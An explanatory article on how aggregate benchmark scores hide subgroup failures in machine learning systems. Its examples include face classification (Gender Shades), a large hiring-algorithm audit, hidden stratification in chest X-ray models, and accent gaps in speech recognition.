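# Why systems that pass internal benchmarks can still fail particular groups of people in use

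## What a benchmark score says, and what it leaves out

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. Developers use benchmarks to compare systems and to decide whether a new one is ready for release. They usually look at one number, such as the percentage of cases the system got right. A system can score well and still make far more mistakes for some of the people who use it, or some of the people it judges, than for everyone else. Researchers have measured such gaps in fields including medicine, hiring, policing and speech recognition.

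Benchmarking came to AI partly from the computer industry. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, describe how buyers in the 1960s compared rival machines by their speed on standard tasks. In the mid-1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation, with support from the US defence research agency DARPA, adopted an arrangement that still shapes the field, in which competitors train on the same public data and a referee scores every entry by the same rule. This allowed researchers who had been getting results twice a year to check an idea every hour.

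### From data collection to launch

A hypothetical company wants to sell clinics a program that reads each patient's message and decides whether a nurse should phone the patient the same day. To build it, the company collects 100,000 old messages from a dozen clinics and pays nurses to label each one "call today" or "can wait". It then shuffles the messages and sets 10,000 aside.

The remaining 90,000 messages are the training data. The program adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the nurses' labels on these messages as closely as possible. The 10,000 messages set aside from the same collection are the held-out test set, used only for scoring. Because the program was not trained on them, it cannot have memorised their labels, and its score is a fair estimate of how it will do on new messages of the same kind. The European Union's AI Act contains a legal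 version of this split. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition, defines testing data as data for "an independent evaluation" of a system before it goes on the market or into service.

The 10,000 messages and the rule "one point for each answer that matches the nurse's" together form the company's internal benchmark. Before running it, the managers set a release threshold of 95%, the lowest score at which they will sell the program. *Article 9* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires similar testing for systems the Act classes as high-risk, "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The program scores 95.2%, so the company launches it. Deployment begins when clinics in other towns start running their patients' messages through it.

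The 95.2% may not show how accurate the program will be in those clinics. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, credits benchmarks with driving much of the field's progress. It also reports that rankings of image classifiers carried over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, but their accuracy figures did not, even between similar datasets. A benchmark can therefore be a good guide to which of two programs is better without reliably predicting how often either will be right in a given clinic, and a release threshold depends on that prediction. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to match test conditions to the conditions of use as far as is practical. The network, which comprises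 nine countries and the European Union, uses the term "external validity" for whether test results hold in the real world.

### The score as a weighted average

Even if the clinics' messages were exactly like the test messages, the score would leave something out. Divide the test cases into groups, so that every case belongs to one group only. The aggregate score, the one number for all cases together, is then

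overall accuracy = (share of cases in group 1 × accuracy in group 1) + (share of cases in group 2 × accuracy in group 2) + …

and so on through all the groups, with the shares adding up to 100%. Each group counts in proportion to its size.

Suppose that 95% of the company's test messages come from patients who write fluent English and 5% from patients who write it as a second language. The program is right on 97% of the first group's messages and 60% of the second's. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 60% = 95.15%, which rounds to the 95.2% that the managers saw. In a test of 10,000 messages, the program gets 285 of the 9,500 fluent messages wrong and 200 of the other 500. The second-language patients' messages are one twentieth of the total but account for about two fifths of the mistakes. The program still clears the threshold, and would do so even if its accuracy for these patients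 were 57%.

The formula also affects what engineers work on. If they raise accuracy on fluent messages by one percentage point, the program gets 95 more messages right and the overall score rises by 0.95 points. To get the same gain from the 500 second-language messages, they would have to raise accuracy on them by 19 points. A team whose target is the overall score therefore has a strong reason to start with the larger group, where a small improvement raises the score more. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how language models handle rare material, reports that the standard industry leaderboards rarely break results down by group, so public comparisons do little to correct this incentive.

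The shares in the formula also depend on the test set, not the program. In a clinic where 30% of messages come from second-language writers, the same program with the same two accuracies would be right 85.9% of the time. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measures how evenly performance is spread over a benchmark's subject areas. Removing questions from the most uneven benchmarks to rebalance them shifted the models' overall accuracy by statistically significant amounts, while scores on the even benchmarks tended to stay about the same. In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), a review of 107 survey papers on evaluation across machine learning, Liao, Taori and colleagues write that a single performance number "creates an illusion of simplicity".

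### Selective failure

The second-language patients are a subgroup, which is a set of the people or cases a system handles that share a trait. The trait may be skin tone, language, age, the hospital that took a scan or the job an applicant wants. Selective failure occurs when a system's error rate is much higher for one subgroup than for the rest, while its aggregate score stays acceptable.

A program that works poorly for everyone is in some ways an easier problem than one that fails only some groups. If the message sorter were right 70% of the time for all patients, it would miss its threshold and the company would not release it. If the company released it anyway, every clinic would notice within days. A program that fails only some groups can pass the test, and after launch most users have no complaint, but their experience doesn't show how well it works for the others. At the rates above,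 a fluent writer who sends ten messages a year can expect about one mistake every three years, while a second-language writer who sends the same number can expect four mistakes every year.

*KAISEN* (2026), a paper on how to audit programs that estimate patients' medical risk, notes that such a program can pass a conventional validation review and still make different errors for patients who differ in insurance status, income or neighbourhood deprivation. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, argue that researchers who use language models to answer surveys in place of people should have to report accuracy for subgroups before calling the method valid, because those groups are often the ones most affected by the resulting decisions.

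### Two kinds of mistake

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but the two kinds of mistake a yes-or-no program can make are seldom equally harmful. A false positive is a yes where the correct answer is no, as when the sorter flags a patient for a call who could have waited. A false negative is a no where the correct answer is yes, so a patient who needs a nurse today does not hear from one. The false positive rate is the share of actual "no" cases that the program marks yes, and the false negative rate is the share of actual "yes" cases that it marks no.

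Suppose that 200 of the 500 second-language messages need a call the same day and 300 can wait. One version of the program misses 160 of the urgent messages and raises 40 false alarms; another misses 20 and raises 180. Both make 200 mistakes, so their accuracy for these patients is 60%. But the first version has a false negative rate of 80%, which means it leaves four out of five urgent patients waiting. The second misses only one in ten, but its false positive rate is 60%, and handling the false alarms takes up a good part of the nurses' day.

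When a condition is rare, accuracy can be close to meaningless. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin-cancer app that is claimed to detect melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. If two people in a thousand have a melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is also right 99.8% of the time, even though it misses every melanoma. A developer could instead count each missed cancer as equal to some number of false alarms, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues regard choosing that number as a moral judgement that no technical method can settle.

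A model can also have high accuracy within a subgroup while missing most of the true cases, so reporting accuracy group by group does not fully solve the problem. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) gives results for subgroups that an automatic search picked out. Among men with a high body mass index, the model's accuracy was 89%, but it found only about 10% of the true cases, plus or minus ten percentage points. Among patients with support devices who needed an interpreter, accuracy was also 89%, but the model found 37% of the true cases. Accuracy was high because most patients in these groups did not have the condition, and the model was nearly always right about them.

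Which error matters more depends on the use. A missed melanoma can be fatal, while a false alarm usually leads to a further examination. In a police face search, however, a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion. In hiring, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves the decision to the employer, who may care more about not missing strong candidates or about filtering out weak ones. An employer with plenty of applicants may hardly notice a high false negative rate among older candidates, for example, but those candidates would notice it.

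### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the study that made this problem widely known, dealt with software that labels photographs of faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two test sets. IJB-A was a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, designed for geographic diversity, and Adience was a research benchmark with 2,194 people whose skin type they could label. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A.

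So they built a test set of their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for the high share of women in parliament and for the contrast in skin tone. A dermatologist assigned the final skin types on a standard six-point scale. In the new set 46.4% of the people had darker skin and 44.6% were women. Buolamwini and Gebru then ran three commercial products on it, with these error rates:

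| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

As Buolamwini and Gebru remark, a company could point to the first column as evidence that its product was ready for the market. An older benchmark would have made the case look stronger still. If one combines IBM's four group error rates in the proportions of IJB-A, the overall error drops from 12.1% to about 5%, and a product that mislabels a third of darker-skinned women scores about 95%. (The sum changes only the mix of people. IJB-A's photographs vary more in pose and lighting, so the real figures would differ.)

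To check whether poorer photographs of the African parliamentarians explained the pattern, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African members alone, whose portraits matched the European ones in resolution. The pattern held, and every error that Microsoft's product made in this group was on a darker-skinned woman. They were less certain about the cause, but suggested that skin tone might correlate with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were scarce in the products' training data.

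Within seven months, all three companies had released new versions that cut the error rate for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. But the pattern has not gone away. *CIFA* (2026) tested two common model designs on three public face datasets and found overall accuracy of 92.3% to 98.9%, with accuracy for the worst subgroup as low as 65.9%.

Errors that affect a particular group can go unnoticed for several reasons. An average score can hide them even when the test includes members of the group. If the training data has too few examples of the group, test cases from the same source will too. Sometimes the answer key is wrong for the group, or the test includes so few of its members that a bad result could be chance. Designers of cars and other machines may assume a typical body, and designers of language models may assume a typical way of writing. Even when a test produces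 a warning, developers and operators can miss it or overrule it, and regulators and auditors may not catch the errors they let through.

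## How an average hides a failing group

### Dilution and cancellation

An average can look good while a group is failing, either because the group is too small to move the score much (dilution) or because errors in opposite directions offset each other (cancellation). The message sorter was a case of dilution. A group can't lower overall accuracy by more than its share of the cases, so a program that gets every answer wrong for a group with 2% of the cases loses only two percentage points.

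Cancellation can happen to a group of any size. Suppose an employer uses one screening tool for two jobs, and that 100 people from group B and 100 from group W apply for each. The tool recommends these numbers:

| | Warehouse | Finance | Both jobs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Group W | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Lower rate ÷ higher rate | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

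An auditor who sees only the last column finds that the tool recommends both groups at the same rate. But in finance it recommends group B at 0.6 times the rate of group W, and in the warehouse it favours group B. These gaps cancel out in the average, but an accountant from group B whom the tool turns down gains nothing when it recommends other members of the group for warehouse work.

### The four-fifths rule

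US hiring guidance has a standard test for gaps like these. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, hence the name "four-fifths rule". The standard, which comes from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law on job discrimination, has a second condition: the gap must be too large to put down to chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, check this with a z-test:

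z = (difference between the two selection rates) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the selection rate of the two groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. A z of 1.96 or more counts as significant, because chance alone produces a gap that large, in one direction or the other, only about one time in twenty. In the finance job above, p is 40% and z is 2.9, so the job fails both parts of the test. If only ten people from each group had applied and each group's selection rate had stayed the same, z would be 0.9 and the job would pass, although its impact ratio would still be 0.6.

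A job that fails both parts shows "adverse impact". That can be enough to start an investigation, but it does not prove the employer broke the law, because the employer may be able to show that the procedure serves a real business need.

### Four million job applications

Bommasani and colleagues applied this test to the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

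Pymetrics assesses applicants to these employers with 12 or 16 short online games rather than a CV. The games measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job from those of random people in its database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and anyone below 0.5 gets the label "do not recommend". About 42% of applications get this label. Since the average position drew 2,404 applications, Bommasani and colleagues treat the label as equivalent to rejection.

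The company had reason to think its models were fair. It tries to remove bias from each one before release, and outside researchers whom it paid to inspect seven models confirmed that the training process included a constraint against adverse impact. Its own researchers also studied results for real candidates. For 52 models with enough Black candidates to compare, they found an average impact ratio of 0.93 between Black and White candidates, well above 0.8. But the ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10. If they followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have fallen below 0.8, and those models can't be identified from the average.

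The result again looks acceptable when all the applications in the new dataset are pooled. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. That left 772 positions for comparing Black applicants with the most-selected group. With hundreds of significance tests, some positions will fail by chance, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a stricter test designed so that only about 5% of the positions it flags should be false alarms. After the correction, 82 of the 772 positions, or 10.6%, showed adverse impact on Black applicants. Without it, the number was 136, or 17.6%. Bommasani and colleagues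 note that this uncorrected figure may matter just as much in practice, because the agency can investigate a single employer over a single job.

Those 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, 25.9% of the total that Black applicants submitted. (Some accounts, including Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, give this as 26% of Black *applicants*, but 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position.) The share of applications is much larger than the share of positions because the flagged positions tended to be popular. This is partly because the test detects a gap more easily when many people apply. Adverse impact against Asian applicants appeared in 5.3% of positions, which received 14.7% of their applications. If the models had recommended both groups at these positions as often as the most-selected group, about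 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

Sorting the positions by type of work did not bring the problem into view either. The figures for Black applicants, by occupation, were:

| Type of work | Impact ratio for the whole category | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.87 | 34 | 5 |
| Business and finance | 0.83 | 115 | 16 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 48 | 8 |
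| Architecture and engineering | 0.65 | 8 | 2 |
| Legal | 0.82 | 11 | 2 |
| Sales | 0.94 | 64 | 2 |
| Office and administrative | 0.83 | 41 | 3 |

Only architecture and engineering falls below 0.8 as a category. In computing, one position in six shows adverse impact while the category as a whole passes. (The ratios in the middle column seem to be averages over positions. The same calculation gives 0.84 for all jobs together, against 0.90 from the pooled rates.)

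Most of the concealment in this study seems to come from dilution, the averaging of bad positions with a larger number of acceptable ones. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, described it as cancellation in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Q&A*. She gave the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, and said that this was roughly what they had found. The published numbers look more like dilution. At the 82 flagged positions, the models recommended Black applicants at a rate about 29 percentage points below the most-selected group. A gap of that size in a quarter of Black applicants' applications lowers their pooled rate by about 7 points. To fail the four-fifths rule, the pooled rate would have had to drop to 46.6%, almost 12 points below the White rate. Strong cancellation should also produce many positions where White applicants did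 badly, as group W did in the warehouse, but after correction there were only four out of 877. Smaller advantages for Black applicants at other positions may still have offset part of the gap.

### What the hiring data can and cannot support

About 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues think their totals are too low because they could not count affected applicants who left the question blank and had to drop positions with too few answers. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the rates are less certain, because people who state their race may differ in other ways from people who don't.

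The data is also international. Only about a third of the applicants who gave a country named the United States, and the most common city was London. Bana told Smith that some positions in earlier research were overseas and may not have been covered by US employment law, but the same must be true of many positions in her own study. For those jobs, the four-fifths rule is a convenient measure with no legal force.

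The study also doesn't show why the gaps arose. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games is a proxy for race. One game measures tolerance for risk by having players inflate balloons, and she repeated a friend's remark that risk looks different to someone at the poverty line. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and they don't know how hiring managers used the recommendations. Pymetrics is one vendor with an unusual method, so a tool that reads CVs might do better or worse.

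Lichtenberg reported in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026) that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. Pymetrics had provided the data voluntarily, under an agreement that let it remove confidential information but not block or change the findings. Bommasani and colleagues worry that the result will discourage other vendors from sharing their data.

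The study also found that the models rejected some people everywhere they applied, a group that no demographic breakdown would reveal. Pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for up to 330 days, so several employers may be judging the same performance. Of those who applied to four positions, 10%, or roughly 3,600 people, got no recommendation. If every application had carried an independent 42% chance of rejection, the figure would have been about 3%. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent made-up CVs to 108 large US firms, and the number of applicants whom every firm turned down was close to what independent decisions would produce.

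These people were viable candidates by the models' criteria. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and each of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people don't apply for 495 jobs. In a more realistic simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below one in a thousand. If the decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

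### A subgroup nobody labelled

In the hiring study, the records listed the position for every application, so anyone with the data could have separated the applications by job. In medicine, the group that fails may be a subtype of disease that nobody recorded. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different and carry different risks. If the test set records only the broad label, developers cannot calculate a score for each kind, and the overall score mostly reflects the common kinds.

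One example is a model that looks for broken hips in X-rays. It found 98.1% of the 643 fractures in the data. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by location and appearance, which showed that the model had found only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Those 38 made up 6% of the fractures but, going by these rates, about a third of the misses. If the model had missed all 38, it would still have found about 93% of fractures overall. A doctor can usually see a badly displaced fracture without help, so a second reader would be most useful for the subtle ones.

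Their best-known example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. A pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

The model came from another researcher's reproduction of a well-known chest X-ray system, trained on a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. He then checked the pneumothorax images in the test set and found that 80% of them showed a drain.

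The measure here is AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the condition than to a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For pneumothorax as a whole the AUC was 0.87, close to the published figure for the original system. It was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without. (An 80–20 weighting of 0.94 and 0.77 would give 0.91, so the three figures cannot all come from one set of comparison images in those proportions.)

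Most of the images labelled "pneumothorax" contained a drain, which is easy to see. A model can therefore score well by finding the drain, even though doctors insert it after making the diagnosis. Researchers use the term "spurious correlation" for a feature like this, which predicts the answer in the collected data but would not help where the model is needed. A hospital would want the model to catch collapsed lungs that no one has noticed yet, but it did worst on the patients who had them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that a regulator could approve such a model based on its overall result.

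However, much of the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 may come from wrong labels. Oakden-Rayner's *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), a review of the labels in the same collection, found that the pneumothorax label was right for about 90% of the images that carried it, but for only 60% of those without a drain. These percentages appear to describe the labels, although the hidden stratification paper reports them in a way that suggests they describe the model. If 40% of the undrained lungs labelled as collapsed in the test set were not collapsed, even a perfect model would score only about 0.80 on that group, because it would rank the mislabelled images no higher than the healthy ones.

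*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence that models rely on the drain. It examined a known gap between men and women in how well models detect pneumothorax. Drains appeared at different rates in men's and women's images, and with this natural mix the gap was statistically significant (p < 0.001). When the researchers balanced the test so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the gap was no longer significant (p > 0.1). They conclude that the drain explains a large part of the gap. A hospital that had broken down its results by sex would have seen the gap but might have looked for a biological cause.

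### Which level, and who decides

The hiring results change with the level of detail. When all of the vendor's positions are pooled, no racial group falls below 0.8. When positions are examined separately, 25.9% of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black applicants. By sex alone, only 0.6% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on women. But when Bommasani and colleagues split applicants by both race and sex, they found that 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Part of that rise is mechanical, because the best-treated group tends to have a higher rate when more groups are compared. Each further split also leaves fewer people in each group, which makes the results noisier.

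The right level of analysis depends on the purpose of the test. A pooled figure is a fair way to check whether a vendor's models favour one race overall. But a rejected applicant's complaint is about one job, and US guidance on discrimination also assesses each job separately. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, told its readers that the law already requires position-by-position analysis. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but could still recommend equal numbers of men and women overall.

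In medicine, a split matters when it separates cases where a mistake has different consequences. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a model that sorts X-rays of limbs into normal and abnormal, and found an AUC of 0.76 for degenerative joint disease against 0.91 overall. They thought this gap was unlikely to matter because the disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. Auditors usually start with demographic categories, which may miss the split that matters. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found no significant association between race and missed abnormalities in breast X-rays, but the models were more likely to miss architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of the tissue, even after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age.

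Whoever collects the data often makes the choice without noticing. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* points out that evaluators can score a subgroup only if the records say who belongs to it. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, lists tumour grade, stage, earlier treatment and the scanner that made the image as places where failures come to light. A cancer laboratory that wants results for any of these must decide to record it before the test. Kutzner and colleagues, writing about simulated survey respondents, want researchers to name their subgroups before they see any results, which would stop a developer from choosing the most flattering breakdown afterwards. Naming subgroups in advance would not have helped with the collapsed lungs, because the radiologist thought of chest drains only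 after looking at the errors.

In hiring, the vendor holds the data for every client and can choose how to pool it, while each employer sees only its own jobs. Official guidance for New York City's law on hiring audits appears to let auditors merge data from several employers. But Bana told Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that the hiring company bears the legal risk, not the vendor. In the interview with Smith, Rishi Bommasani advised vendors to measure adverse impact separately for each model and each use of it, and employers to ask for those figures before they buy.

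## How gaps in training data become gaps in accuracy

A breakdown by group shows which groups a model fails, but not why. Often the training data contains few examples from those groups, and standard training gives them little weight.

### Why training favours common cases

The message sorter from the first section starts with arbitrary parameters. Training software runs it on a batch of, say, 100 messages and calculates its average error. The software then works out how a small change in each parameter would affect that average, makes the changes that lower it, and repeats the process with new batches many thousands of times. A typical batch holds about 95 messages from fluent writers and five from people who write English as a second language, so the fluent messages mostly determine how the parameters change.

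A shortage of training messages from second-language writers does no harm where they write as fluent writers do. "Crushing chest pain" is urgent whoever writes it, so a program that learns this from fluent writers will get it right for everyone. But some phrases call for different answers depending on who writes them. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 training messages containing the phrase "some pain", 950 come from fluent writers and 50 from second-language writers. Only 10% of the fluent writers need a call that day, compared with 70% of the second-language writers, because many of them use the phrase for severe pain when they don't know a stronger one.

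If the program gives all these messages the same answer, "can wait" produces 130 mistakes (95 fluent, 35 second-language) and "call today" produces 870. So the program learns to answer "can wait", which is wrong for 35 of the 50 second-language writers. It could cut the total to 110 mistakes by using other clues, such as grammar, to tell the groups apart and give each its own answer. But avoiding 20 mistakes in 90,000 messages lowers the average error by only 0.02 percentage points, and the program would have to learn the exception from 50 examples.

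### How far doubling a group's data helps

In 2021, Rolf and colleagues proposed a formula for how a group's error depends on the size and make-up of the training data:

group's error = a / m^p + b / n^q + c

Here m is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the number from all groups together, including this one. The term with m covers what a model can learn only from the group's own examples, and the term with n covers what it can learn from anyone's. The constants a and b set how large these terms are, and the exponents p and q set how fast they shrink as the data grows. The constant c is the error that would remain however much data the developer collected. All five constants differ from group to group, and researchers estimate them by training many models on datasets of different sizes and mixes.

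For the second-language patients, m is 4,500 and n is 90,000. With a = 13.42, b = 30, c = 0.10 and both exponents at 0.5, the formula gives the 40% error rate from the first section. These constants are invented, but they show what different purchases of data would achieve:

| Training data | Part that depends on m | Part that depends on n | Floor | Group's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 90,000 messages | 20.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 40.0% |
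| 4,500 more fluent messages | 20.0 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 39.8% |
| 4,500 more second-language messages | 14.1 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 33.9% |
| 13,500 more second-language messages | 10.0 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 29.3% |

Doubling the group's data lowers its error rate by about six percentage points, while adding the same number of messages from fluent writers lowers it by 0.2 points. A second doubling takes twice as many new messages and lowers the error rate by less. No amount of data will bring it below 10%, although the rate for fluent writers is already 3%.

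The same 40% could also consist of 5 points that depend on m, 5 that depend on n and a floor of 30. Doubling the group's data would then reduce the error only to 38.4%. A developer who knows only the group's current error rate can't tell these situations apart. Fitting the formula is also difficult. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried curves of this kind in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* and found that small changes in the data altered the results substantially, as Rolf and colleagues had also reported. The formula is probably more useful for thinking about a gap than for forecasting its size.

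### Bias, variance and noise

What makes up the floor? Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error into three components:

group's error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the same inputs. If 30% of the second-language writers who report "some pain" can wait, and nothing else in their messages sets them apart, the best rule still gets 30% of them wrong. Bias, in this statistical sense, is error that arises because the model's typical answer differs from the best rule's, often because the model is too simple. A program that can give only one answer to "some pain" has this problem. Variance is error from the luck of the draw: a different 50 messages would have produced a somewhat different program. (For yes-or-no answers, the formula needs weights, because a chance departure from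 a wrong answer produces a right one.)

More examples from the group reduce variance. To reduce noise, the developer has to measure something new, for instance by asking patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10. To reduce bias, the developer needs a more flexible model. Training a separate model for each group can add flexibility, but when Chen and colleagues tried it, errors rose in both groups because each model had less data. They also proved that if two groups differ in noise, no model can give them equal average error unless it gets more information or does worse than it could for at least one of them.

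The floor in the scaling formula consists of noise and any bias that remains with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues estimated it by training models on larger and larger samples and extending the curve. One of their models used US census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap between women's and men's false negative rates by 40%. They estimated that, even with unlimited data, the sexes would still differ by about 4 percentage points in false negative rate and 8 in false positive rate.

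The job categories may cause part of the remaining gap. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available facts explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, finer job categories would help more than data on more people. But they estimated that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented sex could eliminate the gap in predicting book review ratings.

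A group that makes up a small share of the data can still have a low error rate. Chen and colleagues used a model to predict deaths in intensive care from the hospital notes of 25,879 patients. White patients made up 70.8% of the data, but the model's error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%.

### Speech transcription

The standard measure of a speech recogniser, a program that turns speech into text, is the word error rate. It compares the program's transcript with a careful human one:

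word error rate = (words substituted + words left out + words inserted) / words in the human transcript

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested speech recognition products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. It used recorded interviews with 73 Black speakers from three places in the eastern United States and 42 white speakers from two in California. The researchers selected 2,141 snippets from each group, matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender, totaling 19.8 hours across both groups.

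The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The most accurate product, Microsoft's, still had rates of 0.27 and 0.15. In 23% of Black speakers' snippets, the error rate was above one half, high enough to make the transcript useless, compared with 1.6% of white speakers'.

Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause. A recogniser of that period typically combined an acoustic model, which matches sounds to words, with a language model, which predicts likely word sequences. Vocabulary did not seem to explain the gap, since the products' known words covered 98% to 99% of what both groups said. So they compared 206 pairs of short phrases that a Black and a white speaker had said in identical words, such as "and my mother was a". The products still made about twice as many errors for the Black speakers, which suggested that the difference lay in pronunciation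 and rhythm. They concluded that the acoustic models had probably been trained on too little audio from Black speakers, but they inferred this from the errors and did not examine the companies' training data.

The speakers' home regions could explain some of the difference, but the products seem to have had trouble with African American English, which not all Black speakers use to the same degree. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used far fewer features of the dialect than those from Washington or rural North Carolina, and their median error rate was 0.20, close to the rates at the two Californian sites.

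Training sets have since become much larger. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, learned from 680,000 hours of speech. In *Connecting the Dots* (2026), Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues examined whether this growth has closed the gaps. They ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings of different English accents, none of which the developers had used for testing. In each set they compared a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British, with the accent that had the highest average error.

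The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese speakers of English reading from *The Little Prince*. These gaps are larger than the typical one because they are for the worst accent. The gap declined over time by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight sets. In one of those two, the gap for Irish English widened again with each of the last few releases, and for the newest system, from November 2025, it was back at its historical average.

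A newer system could also be much worse than an older one. On one set of short sentences, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS, which was built mainly to cover more languages, than with an earlier version of Whisper. The increases for mainstream American English were much smaller. Developers may not notice such setbacks, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports considered varied accents at all.

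The developers increased n in the scaling formula, but nobody outside the companies knows how much m grew for each accent. The study therefore shows that more data in general does not reliably close accent gaps, but it leaves open what more data from the affected speakers would do.

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) tested five speech recognisers on 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers and traced errors to two features of African American English. Shortening final consonants, as when "test" becomes "tes'", mostly made the recognisers get that one word wrong. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", had a larger effect on the error rate of the whole utterance. Larger or better-trained versions of the same recogniser made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

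This seems to conflict with the 2020 finding that pronunciation rather than grammar caused the gap. However, the snippets that Koenecke and colleagues analysed for dialect averaged 3.5 pronunciation features and only 0.5 grammatical ones. A grammatical feature can reduce accuracy more each time it occurs and still account for little of the total gap.

Results also differ by sex. In the 2020 test, the error rate was 0.41 for Black men and 0.30 for Black women. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes a later study of four American dialects in which recognisers did worst for women who spoke minority dialects. A developer therefore can't assume that the same subgroup will always need the extra data.

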